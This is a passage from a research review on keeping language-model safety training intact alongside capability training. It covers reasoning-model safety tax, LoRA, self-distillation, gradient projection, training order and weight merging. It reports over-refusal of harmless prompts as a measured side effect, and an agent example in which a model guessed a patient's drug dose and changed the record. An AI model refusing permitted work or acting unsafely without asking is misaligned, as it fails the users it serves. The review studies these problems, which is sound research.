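The benefit appeared in all four combinations of datasets at 135 million weights. It mostly held at 1 billion, but early exposure to instruction data did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering those instructions and learning music. Early exposure did help in a run that used Tülu 3's supervised data, which includes safety examples. The team also studied OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining they could not change. During chemistry training, its performance fell about a quarter as much on examples already familiar to its base model as on unfamiliar ones, even when the post-trained model had done equally well on both.

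All these results measure loss, not behaviour. Feng and colleagues did not test whether any model refused harmful requests, before or after fine-tuning.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, using a model with 1.7 billion weights whose pretraining text included refusals and safe rewrites of harmful documents. They gave this model and a conventionally pretrained one the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned both on school mathematics. The conventional model's average ASR rose by 11.6 points, while the safety-pretrained model largely kept its refusals. But the safety-pretrained model averaged 27.4% on three general benchmarks, far below the conventional model's score. It had also seen much more safety data overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

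They then used output matching to transfer the safer behaviour. The conventional model wrote responses to safety prompts and was trained to match the safety-pretrained model's predictions at each token. After this and the usual safety post-training, mathematics training raised ASR by 5.0 points instead of 11.6, and the average on the general benchmarks was 48.2%. Output matching taught the conventional model new refusals here because the model it was trained to match was safer.

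## Safety training after capability training

If capability training erodes refusals, developers can train for safety last so that no later stage undoes it. But safety training may then damage the new skill, as it appeared to do in Lee and colleagues' sequential vision-language model. The clearest measurements of this damage come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

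### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers built by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked solutions. They trained all of its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In one version of the data, DirectRefusal, every answer has the same short piece of thinking followed immediately by a refusal. In the other, from the SafeChain dataset, the answers contain long reasoning.

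The table shows accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer, all in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

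DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by about 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its drop on AIME was 10 points, or three problems out of 30.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on two other reasoning models, both built on the same Qwen model, are more mixed. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points on each. SafeChain lowered it by only 1 point on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, where harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points and made the model no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO-32B lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, the loss looks more like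 damage from badly suited training than a necessary result of making a model safer.

DirectRefusal is also an extreme way to train a reasoning model. All 5,000 examples contain the same short thinking, and none is an ordinary question, so the model may learn to stop thinking early or to refuse. The study did not measure over-refusal, and a refused mathematics problem would count as lost reasoning. It also included no reasoning problems in the safety stage, whereas SafeWork-R1 kept capability tasks in its safety stage.

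*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the safety tax against the reasoning model as it was just before safety training. By that measure, s1.1-32B lost 30.9 points with DirectRefusal. The loss is 8.3 points when measured against Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model the whole process started from. To reduce the tax, *SAVeR²* uses a short supervised stage that teaches the model to reason about safety, followed by reinforcement learning on moderately difficult prompts with rewards that a program can check.

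Other remedies change the data or limit which weights training can update. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists examples of both, including safety data that activates the model's existing knowledge about harm and a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

### A rank-1 safety update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA. They used rank 1, the smallest possible, and applied LoRA only to the MLP layers, which transform each token's internal state separately. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights.

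Full fine-tuning again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe, while their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original models'. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14B model's in programming, and the 7B model improved. Training on refusal data of this kind therefore doesn't have to do much harm to reasoning. Much of the damage from full fine-tuning seems to come from letting the update spread across the weights.

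The two researchers measured this spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that make up most of a change to a weight matrix. For full fine-tuning of the 14B model, it was about 40 to 100 in most layers. Since a single direction was enough to teach refusal, most of those changes were probably unnecessary. Restricting LoRA to 16 middle layers worked nearly as well as using all 48, and better than using early or late layers.

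Their theory shows how such changes can do harm even when the goals don't conflict. It uses a linear model in which the inputs for an old task and a new task vary along separate directions, so one set of weights could do both almost perfectly. The new task's inputs also contain faint noise along the old task's directions. The old weights turn this noise into small errors, and full fine-tuning removes the errors by shrinking those weights to zero. The model loses the old skill because doing well on the new data doesn't require it.

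LoRA has too few directions to do this thoroughly. It spends its rank on the new task first, and only the spare rank erases the old one. Up to a small error, the loss on the old task is at most

*C* × (*r* − *r*<sub>new</sub>) / *d*<sub>old</sub>

where *C* is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely, *r* is the LoRA rank, *r*<sub>new</sub> is the rank the new task needs, and *d*<sub>old</sub> is the stable rank of the old skill. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the developer uses rank 4. If the old skill has a stable rank of 118.5, it loses at most 2.5% of *C*. If its stable rank is 1.2, the bound exceeds *C* and guarantees nothing.

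The theorem describes training that runs until the loss stops falling. If the noise is faint, training would take a long time to erase the old skill, so the theorem may not explain damage from five passes over 1,000 examples.

The theory predicts that LoRA helps less when the old skill is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and other abilities. They suggest that following instructions involves fewer directions than reasoning does, but this model was much smaller than the others, which could also explain the result. LoRA does not always protect existing skills, since Cai and colleagues used it in the safety tuning that badly damaged Llama's mathematics. The reasoning experiments used only harmful requests without jailbreaks and did not measure over-refusal.

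### Training on the model's own responses

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, blame part of the tax on fixed example answers. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce every token of an answer, including many that have nothing to do with safety and that it would not have chosen itself. Their alternative, OPSA, works as follows:

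1. The model writes a response to a harmful or harmless prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same prompt and response, along with an extra instruction. For harmful prompts the instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages help.
3. At each token, training moves the model's predictions towards those of the instructed copy.

The model is not given the extra instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour itself. Where its outputs already match the copy's, the update is small. Their outputs differed most over the first ten tokens of responses to harmful prompts, which fits the evidence that refusal depends on the opening of a reply.

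The team compared OPSA with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used SafeChain answers from a larger model. The other, ThinkSafe, used safe answers that the model being trained had written earlier under an instruction to refuse. All three methods drew on the same set of prompts and updated all the weights. The table gives average percentages over five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

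| Safety training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

On average, OPSA made the models much safer and lowered their reasoning and code scores by less than half a point, but the smallest model's MATH-500 score fell from 75.7% to 64.1%. The main remaining side effect was over-refusal, which a study that measured only reasoning and harmful answers would have missed. The original models refused at most 0.5% of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, and after OPSA they refused between 8% and 21%.

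Fu and colleagues credit the improvement over ThinkSafe to training on responses the model writes as it learns. But OPSA also trains the model to match the copy's full predictions, whereas ThinkSafe trains it on single written answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this difference strongly affects over-refusal, even with fixed examples. Training the model to match the copy's predictions on ThinkSafe's fixed answers would show how much each change contributes.

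### Projecting safety updates away from capability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply one-sided gradient projection to the safety stage. Earlier sections described methods that protect safety from a capability update. This one, OGPSA, protects capability from a safety update:

1. Choose a small reference set for each ability to protect. The team used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
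2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch from each set. These gradients span the capability subspace.
3. Turn them into perpendicular directions of length 1, dropping any that nearly duplicate another.
4. At every safety step, subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along these directions, then update the weights with what is left.
5. Recompute the subspace at regular intervals, because the gradients change as the weights move. The team did this every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO.

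Suppose a model has three weights, the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0, 0) and the truthfulness gradient is (1, 1, 0). Removing the second gradient's overlap with the first leaves (0, 1, 0), so the capability subspace covers the first two weights. OGPSA removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in this subspace, which turns (−0.3, 0.5, 0.8) into (0, 0, 0.8). The original safety step would raise the helpfulness loss and lower the truthfulness loss, while the projected step changes neither, to first order. Unlike PCGrad, which acts only on conflicting gradients, OGPSA also removes the parts of a safety update that would improve capability.

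The main experiments used 10,000 safety examples to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Each cell below gives the Qwen result and then the Llama result. WildChat is the share of toxic prompts the model refused, and StrongReject measures resistance to two kinds of jailbreak. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and IFEval tests how well the model follows precise instructions. Higher is better in every column.

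| Safety training | WildChat | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 / 15.8 | 44.8 / 56.6 | 3.3 / 1.9 | 64.3 / 67.3 | 73.5 / 71.1 |
| Ordinary | 65.8 / 59.4 | 95.5 / 99.9 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 51.9 / 43.3 | 72.1 / 69.0 |
| LoRA | 69.9 / 80.8 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 29.4 / 16.8 | 64.8 / 61.2 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 35.2 / 17.6 | 73.2 / 75.7 | 3.5 / 4.1 | 56.9 / 59.2 | 70.9 / 66.7 |
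| OGPSA | 63.6 / 45.8 | 97.1 / 94.5 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 64.0 / 57.7 | 70.6 / 70.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and recovered much of the lost ability to follow instructions, and on Qwen, almost all of it. Mixing in general examples also protected capability but lost more of the safety gain and took longer. The supervised stage took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general examples. LoRA did very badly here, although it worked well on reasoning models. Part of the reason may be that its learning rate was 100 times that of full fine-tuning.

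The headline figure in the study overstates the improvement. It is the average percentage change from the untuned model across ten benchmarks, and OGPSA raises it from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. A small change to a very low score is a large percentage change, so it can raise this average a lot. On Qwen, the rise in SimpleQA from 0.5% to 3.0% accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. On Llama, the SimpleQA change adds 15.8 points, more than the whole gain of 13.2, so the other nine benchmarks together got slightly worse.

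In DPO on Qwen, refreshing the subspace every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.4%. Keeping the original subspace throughout gave 1.5%, no better than the 1.6% from ordinary DPO. This agrees with the curvature account, in which a single projection at the start soon becomes outdated.

Results were mixed on whether the reference data must match the ability it protects. In DPO, protecting only the helpfulness direction left SimpleQA at 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2%, as expected. But in supervised fine-tuning, using 200 school mathematics problems as the only reference data raised SimpleQA to 3.4%, from 0.8% without projection, and protected factual recall almost as well as factual questions did. The subspace may capture something general, such as a tendency to answer questions at all, more than separate abilities.

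Sun and colleagues leave measuring gradient conflict to future work, so it is uncertain whether removing conflict explains the gains. In DPO on Qwen, projection raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6, even though it can only slow the immediate fall in the safety loss. None of the ten benchmarks measures over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the extra safety came from better judgement.

### Which order forgets more

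All these studies put safety training last and try to limit its side effects. To compare this order with the reverse, researchers have to run both with the same data. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, did this with the LLaMA-2 7B base model, three capability tasks and three safety tasks. They gave every task 2,261 examples and 100 training steps, and ran each of the nine capability-safety pairs in both orders with three random seeds.

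The capability tasks were science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were ToxiGenQA, where the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and SaFeRDialogues, where the model responds to feedback after an unsafe remark. The team measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the second.

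In all nine pairs, performance on the first task fell more when that task was the safety task. The table gives averages over the pairs, with accuracy in percent and forgetting in percentage points.

| Order | Final capability accuracy | Final safety accuracy | Forgetting of the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, then safety | 65.7 | 95.5 | 3.8 |
| Safety, then capability | 69.2 | 77.6 | 17.9 |

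Putting safety last therefore raised safety accuracy by 18 points and lowered capability by 3.5. These are averages, and the safety losses from capability training varied widely between tasks. Training on science questions lowered BBQ accuracy by 43.5 points but ToxiGenQA accuracy by only 6.9, and SaFeRDialogues never lost more than 4.4 points. Within ToxiGenQA, accuracy fell most for statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks, by 5 to 10 points more than the average.

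The team attributes the forgetting to the curvature of the loss. They estimated the steepest curvature after the first task and found it markedly higher for BBQ and ToxiGenQA than for the capability tasks. SaFeRDialogues had low curvature and little forgetting. Across the six tasks, curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Six tasks is a small sample, but the pattern supports the idea that a sharp minimum makes a behaviour easy to lose. A higher learning rate in the second stage also caused more forgetting, as this explanation predicts.

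After safety training and then capability training, a third stage on 5% of the safety data, or about 113 examples, nearly restored the original safety accuracy and reduced capability only slightly. This adds to the evidence for ending training with a short safety stage.

However, these tests don't measure refusal. The team chose a base model so that refusals would not interfere, and most of the safety tasks had fixed answer choices. After the model was trained on yes-or-no common-sense questions, its accuracy on ToxiGenQA fell to 53.1%, close to guessing between the two labels. The model may have picked up answering habits from the common-sense questions without losing its ability to recognise toxic statements.

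### Agents trained in both orders

Plaut found a very different pattern in agents. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores each run from 0 to 3 on safety and from 0 to 3 on helpfulness.

Safety here mostly means acting carefully on legitimate requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Learning only to refuse is not enough, because a flat refusal typically scores 3 for safety but 0 for helpfulness. The best behaviour, finding a safe approach with the tools and then acting, scores 3 on both.

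The experiments covered four models that their developers had already safety-tuned: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. All four scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut trained them further with DPO on pairs of runs in which one scored at least 2 points higher than the other for safety, for helpfulness or for the average of the two. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing. The model that scored the test runs was always different from the one that scored the training data.

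To compare the orders, Plaut defined the persistence of safety as

[Safety(S→H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

where S is safety training alone, H is helpfulness training alone, and S→H is safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the second stage removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For NeMo 12B with β = 0.05, the three safety scores were 2.385 for S, 1.535 for H and 2.21 for S→H. Persistence is then 0.675/0.85, or 0.79. The persistence of helpfulness uses the same formula with the roles swapped.

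Averaged over the four models, 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training at both values of β. Almost no helpfulness survived later safety training, with averages of 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.04 at β = 0.1. The average scores at β = 0.05 help explain this:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
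| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Helpfulness training alone did not make the models more helpful. The low persistence of helpfulness therefore means that safety training lowered helpfulness to about the same level whether or not helpfulness training had come first, not that it erased a newly learned skill. Safety could also have persisted because the helpfulness training that followed it was weak. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but has not ruled it out.

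This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Ung and colleagues, whose capability training clearly taught the model something new. Safety also persisted in work by Zhao and colleagues, whose models largely kept the safety they had learned in mid-training when later supervised fine-tuning contained only general data. Their mid-training had taught safety and general reasoning together, which may have made the safety harder to lose.

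The order of training made little difference to the finished agents. The last three rows of the table are within about 0.1 of one another on both measures, and safety first was marginally better than safety last on both. Across all the training runs, including joint training, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward line (*R*² = 0.77). But the training data included runs by models such as GPT-5.1, which averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety, so it contained examples of behaviour that was both safe and helpful.

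The joint data may explain why the models did not learn the joint goal. The two joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while each single-goal dataset had more than 10,000, and Plaut made up for this only partly by training for three passes instead of one. The selection rule also suited the goal poorly, because it required the two runs in a pair to differ by at least 2 points in average score. A run that scores 3 on both measures averages 3, a flat refusal averages 1.5, and an unsafe but successful run averages between 1.5 and 2, so the good run leads by at most 1.5 points. The joint pairs therefore mostly contrasted good runs with runs that were bad on both measures, and would rarely, if ever, have shown the model that careful help is better than refusing or rushing ahead.

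The study tested only DPO with LoRA, on one benchmark and on models of at most 14 billion weights. Raising the LoRA rank from 16 to 64 gave similar results, with safety persistence of 0.80 and 0.92 at the two values of β, but full fine-tuning needed more memory than was available. Joint training on preference pairs that compare careful help directly with refusal and with unsafe success would be a much better test of whether the trade-off comes from the goals or from the data.

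## Training separately and merging the weights

The schedules described so far train a single copy of the model, so the developer has to put the safety data before, after or alongside the capability data. Merging avoids that choice because the developer trains one copy for the new skill and another for safety, then combines their weights. Lee and colleagues recommended merging to resolve the conflict they saw between vision-language adaptation and safety tuning.

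### How merging works

Linear merging takes a weighted average of the two models, weight by weight:

θ<sub>merged</sub> = α θ<sub>safe</sub> + (1 − α) θ<sub>cap</sub>

If both models started from the same weights θ₀, this is the same as

θ₀ + α Δ<sub>safe</sub> + (1 − α) Δ<sub>cap</sub>

where each Δ is the change that one kind of training made. An equal merge therefore keeps half of each change. Task arithmetic, a close relative, adds the changes with multipliers that need not sum to 1. Neither method needs further training, so trying another α costs little beyond the evaluation.

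Three other methods appear often in the experiments. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) interpolates between the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES drops the smallest changes, picks one sign for each weight whose changes have opposite signs, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE sets a randomly chosen share of the changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, usually before a linear or TIES merge.

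SLERP multiplies the two models' weights by sin((1 − *t*)Ω)/sin Ω and sin(*t*Ω)/sin Ω and adds the results, where *t* sets the blend and Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. As Ω shrinks, these multipliers approach 1 − *t* and *t*, which is linear merging. Ω is usually very small after short fine-tuning runs from the same model, so if SLERP and linear merging give very different results, the difference probably comes from other settings.

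### Why conflict alone does not favour merging

Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, with these losses:

*L*<sub>cap</sub> = ½ (10(*x* − 1)² + *y*²)

*L*<sub>safe</sub> = ½ (*x*² + 10(*y* − 1)²)

Capability depends mostly on the weight *x* and safety mostly on the weight *y*, but the two goals conflict because the capability loss also pulls *y* towards zero and the safety loss also pulls *x* towards zero.

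| Model | (*x*, *y*) | Capability loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability specialist | (1, 0) | 0 | 5.5 |
| Safety specialist | (0, 1) | 5.5 | 0 |
| Equal merge | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Both changes added in full, starting from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint training, equal weights | (0.91, 0.91) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The equal merge is a much better compromise than either specialist, but its loss on both goals is three times that of joint training, because averaging halves the weight change that each goal needs. Adding the two specialists' weight changes in full almost matches joint training, and multiplying each change by 10/11 first would match it exactly. With a real model, a developer has to find such multipliers by trial and error.

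Both losses in this example are convex, or bowl-shaped. With convex losses, some joint run can match or beat any merged model on both goals, however strongly the goals conflict. So if merging does better in practice, conflict can't be the only reason. Real losses are not convex, and the joint run may also have been poorly set up.

If the loss is convex, a linear merge of two models can't do worse than the worse of the two. If a merge does worse than both, the straight line between their weights crosses a region of higher loss, so the loss isn't convex along that line.

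Merging can also help for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model per dataset, averaged the weights of different combinations, and compared each merged model with one trained on the same datasets mixed together. The accuracies of the merged and mixture-trained models had a correlation of 0.78 for image classification and 0.57 for language tasks. When the team used the merged models' scores to choose a combination for each image task, the merged models averaged 58.7% and the mixture-trained models 52.4%. On language tasks, the averages were nearly equal, at 49.1% and 48.9%.

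On four of the eight image tasks, fine-tuning on any combination made the original model worse, and merging reduced the damage. Tao and colleagues do not establish why, but averaging several models cancels part of each one's change, so the merged model may have stayed closer to the original, which was a good starting point.

### Lee's merged vision-language model

Lee and colleagues merged their sequential model (weight 0.4) with their chat-trained vision model (weight 0.6). The merged model had a text ASR of 0.31%, an image ASR of 0.72% and an image accuracy of 61.6%. It was as safe as the sequential model, which had an accuracy of only 42.3%, and far safer on text than the joint model, which had a text ASR of 44.8%. Merging with TIES or DARE gave similar results, with accuracies of 60.7% and 61.1% respectively and every ASR below 2%.

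This is a good result, but the team did not train the two abilities separately. Both parents descend from the same adapted model, which could already read images, so the merge amounts to

adapted model + 0.4 × safety change + 0.6 × chat change

The extra chat training had hardly affected accuracy or the hidden states, so the merged model may be little more than the adapted model with 40% of its later safety update. A developer could test this by shrinking the safety update without using the chat model. Another useful comparison would be a sequential run with ordinary examples in the safety stage, since adding them reduced over-refusal for Zong and colleagues.

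The team also merged the sequential model with the adapted Tulu-2, which had learned to read images in a separate run. Accuracy was again 61.6%, with a text ASR of 1.22% and an image ASR of 1.79%. Merging is evidently not limited to two versions of one adapted model. But the safety parent could already read images before the merge, and the team didn't merge a vision model with a text-only safety model in these experiments.

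Lee and colleagues chose the weight of 0.4 using the same benchmarks they used to report the result. Their selection score averaged accuracy with 100% minus the mean ASR, so it did not measure over-refusal.

Merging worked less well in the Vicuna replication, where the gain in safety came with a large drop in measured capability. The merged model had a text ASR of 0.79% and an image ASR of 1.12%, and it refused 31.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 92.8% for the sequential model. But its image accuracy was 49.4%, down from 61.1% before safety tuning, whereas the jointly trained model scored 60.9%.

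### Mixing and merging in six languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early direct comparison of merging models and mixing data in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that its developers had not optimised for safety, and worked in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They trained one model only on general data, one only on safety data, and one on a mixture with about 15% safety data. Then they merged the first two in four ways and compared the results with the third.

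Each cell gives the percentage reduction in harmful answers relative to Aya 23, then the win rate, which is the share of general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to Aya 23's. Higher is better for both.

| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 / 70.0 | 39.2 / 70.7 |
| 15% safety data | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 | 68.2 / 75.0 |
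| Linear merge | 49.1 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 / 72.6 | 57.8 / 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mixture on harm reduction and win rate under both training methods, which is the best evidence here for merging. The other merging methods were less consistent. With SFT, linear merging and TIES had higher win rates than the mixture, but their harm reduction was 7.5 and 11.4 points lower.

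The comparison gave merging more chances to succeed. Aakanksha and colleagues tried five blend values for each merging method but only three data mixtures, two of which had only one kind of data. A mixture with 30% or 50% safety data might have matched SLERP. The search may also explain why SLERP did so much better than linear merging, the only method for which the team didn't let the blend vary between parts of the model.

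The DPO results are hard to explain as a simple conflict between safety training and general ability. The model trained only on safety data beat the 15% mixture on both measures, and it also had a higher win rate than the model trained only on general data. If safety training damaged general ability, the safety-only model should have had the lowest win rate of the three. The safety answers may have been better written than the general ones. The mixture was a weak baseline in any case, and the safety-only model also matched or beat the linear and TIES merges on both measures.

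Merging's average safety advantage across the six languages comes from languages other than English. In English, the mixture reduced harmful answers by about 69% under both training methods, and every merge did worse, with reductions of 33% to 60% under DPO. In Hindi, the mixture reduced harmful answers by only 43% with DPO, and all four merges did better.

In another experiment, the team trained six models, one per language, each on a mixture of safety and general data, and merged them with TIES. The merged model outperformed one trained on a single multilingual mixture by up to 6.6% in harm reduction and 3.8% in general performance. Each of the six original models had trained on both safety and general data, so separating the two can't explain the gain.

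Training can also continue after the merge. Joint DPO training after a SLERP merge reduced harm more than merging two models that had each been through DPO (61.2% versus 57.8%), but general quality, measured by win rate, was lower (74.0% versus 78.0%).

### Stronger mixtures and newer merges

In a separate study with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used better mixtures as baselines. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They built three mixtures, selecting the data for one with a rule of thumb, one with a reward model, and one with Hummer, a measure of conflict between datasets. For the merges, they trained a separate model on each of five groups of datasets.

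Their main score is the average percentage gain over the original model on the three goals. The best mixture, Hummer, gained 10.2%. The basic merging methods did worse, with plain averaging gaining 7.4% and TIES only 0.5%. Two other merging methods beat Hummer. TSVM, which compares the main directions of each model's changes and reduces their overlap, gained 13.0%, and RESM, the team's own refinement of TSVM, gained 15.0%. On Mistral-7B, the gap between the better merges and the best mixture nearly disappeared. The best mixture gained 1.5%, and only two of the eleven merging methods that do not use these main directions reached that figure.

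Most of the gain on Llama came from less over-refusal. The table shows two scores in percent. SaladBench measures safe behaviour on harmful prompts, and a higher OR-Bench score means fewer refusals of harmless ones.

| Model | SaladBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Hummer mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| RESM merge | 89.9 | 69.3 |

RESM was slightly less safe than the original on harmful prompts and answered far more harmless ones. Its threshold for refusing had risen, but it also seems to have become better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If we read the two scores as refusal rates, *d′*, which measures this ability, is about 0.7 for the original, 1.2 for plain averaging, 1.4 for the mixture and 1.8 for RESM. This is reasonable evidence that a well-designed merge can beat a carefully selected mixture, although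 Jinluan Yang and colleagues compared many more merging methods than mixtures.

Their joint-training baseline was also weak because the data was unfiltered. The rule-of-thumb mixture gained only 3.9%, while a model trained on just the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets gained 9.7%. Leaving out unhelpful data improved the model nearly as much as using the best mixture did.

### Merging a tuned model with its original

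A developer who has no safety data can merge the tuned model with the version from before tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used

θ<sub>merged</sub> = (1 − λ) θ<sub>original</sub> + λ θ<sub>tuned</sub>

This simply scales the capability update by λ. The curvature account predicts that it should help.

The team fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four harmless tasks and chose λ by performance on held-out task examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with linear merging. Task scores are accuracy for reasoning, the rate of solving a problem within ten attempts for code, and similarity to reference answers for the other two tasks. ASR is measured on HEx-PHI, where the original model scored 1.2%. All figures are percentages.

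| Task | Original score | Tuned score | Merged score | Tuned ASR | Merged ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The merged models were safer and slightly better at the tasks. The full update had apparently changed the weights more than the tasks required, so the developer could undo part of it without hurting task performance. Merging also restored much of the instruction-following ability that tuning had damaged. The changes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

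However, choosing λ by task score alone is risky, because a merged model can score well and still have a high ASR. On medical advice, SLERP gave a slightly higher task score than linear merging, at 57.9%, but left ASR at 24.3%. The two methods should give nearly the same result at the same λ after a short LoRA run, so a larger λ was probably selected for SLERP.

This kind of merge moves a model back towards the original, so it is of little use if the original model was unsafe. Farn and colleagues compared it with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, but not with replay or any other method that uses safety data. They tested harmful requests without jailbreaks and did not measure over-refusal.

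### When the specialists are far apart

Merging is less reliable when training has moved the parents' weights far apart. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. On nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, a linear merge averaged 37.8%, below both the safety model (50.9%) and the reasoning model (64.9%). This suggests that the straight line between the parents' weights crosses a region of higher loss. The merged model also gave harmful answers to 31% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 8% for the safety model.

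TIES and DARE did even worse, averaging 13.5% and 7.3%. Their harmful-answer rates were 2% and 0%, but only because the models had stopped producing coherent text. Ranking the models by that rate alone would have made these two look the safest.

ReasonAny, the method that Junyao Yang and colleagues propose, merges only selected changes:

1. It measures how strongly each weight affects the loss on safety data in the safety model, and on reasoning data in the reasoning model.
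2. It keeps the safety changes at the most sensitive weights and the reasoning changes at the least sensitive ones.
3. It discards any weight that appears in both selections.
4. It adds the remaining changes to the base model.

The team's results support the second step, though it looks odd. Adding the least sensitive 10% of the reasoning changes to the base model gave 83.2% on school mathematics, while adding the most sensitive ones made performance collapse. The final merge averaged 59.3% and matched the safety model's 8% on HarmBench. It still lost some reasoning ability, scoring 33.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 60.0% for the reasoning model. The comparison included only merging methods, so it doesn't show whether joint or sequential training would have done better.

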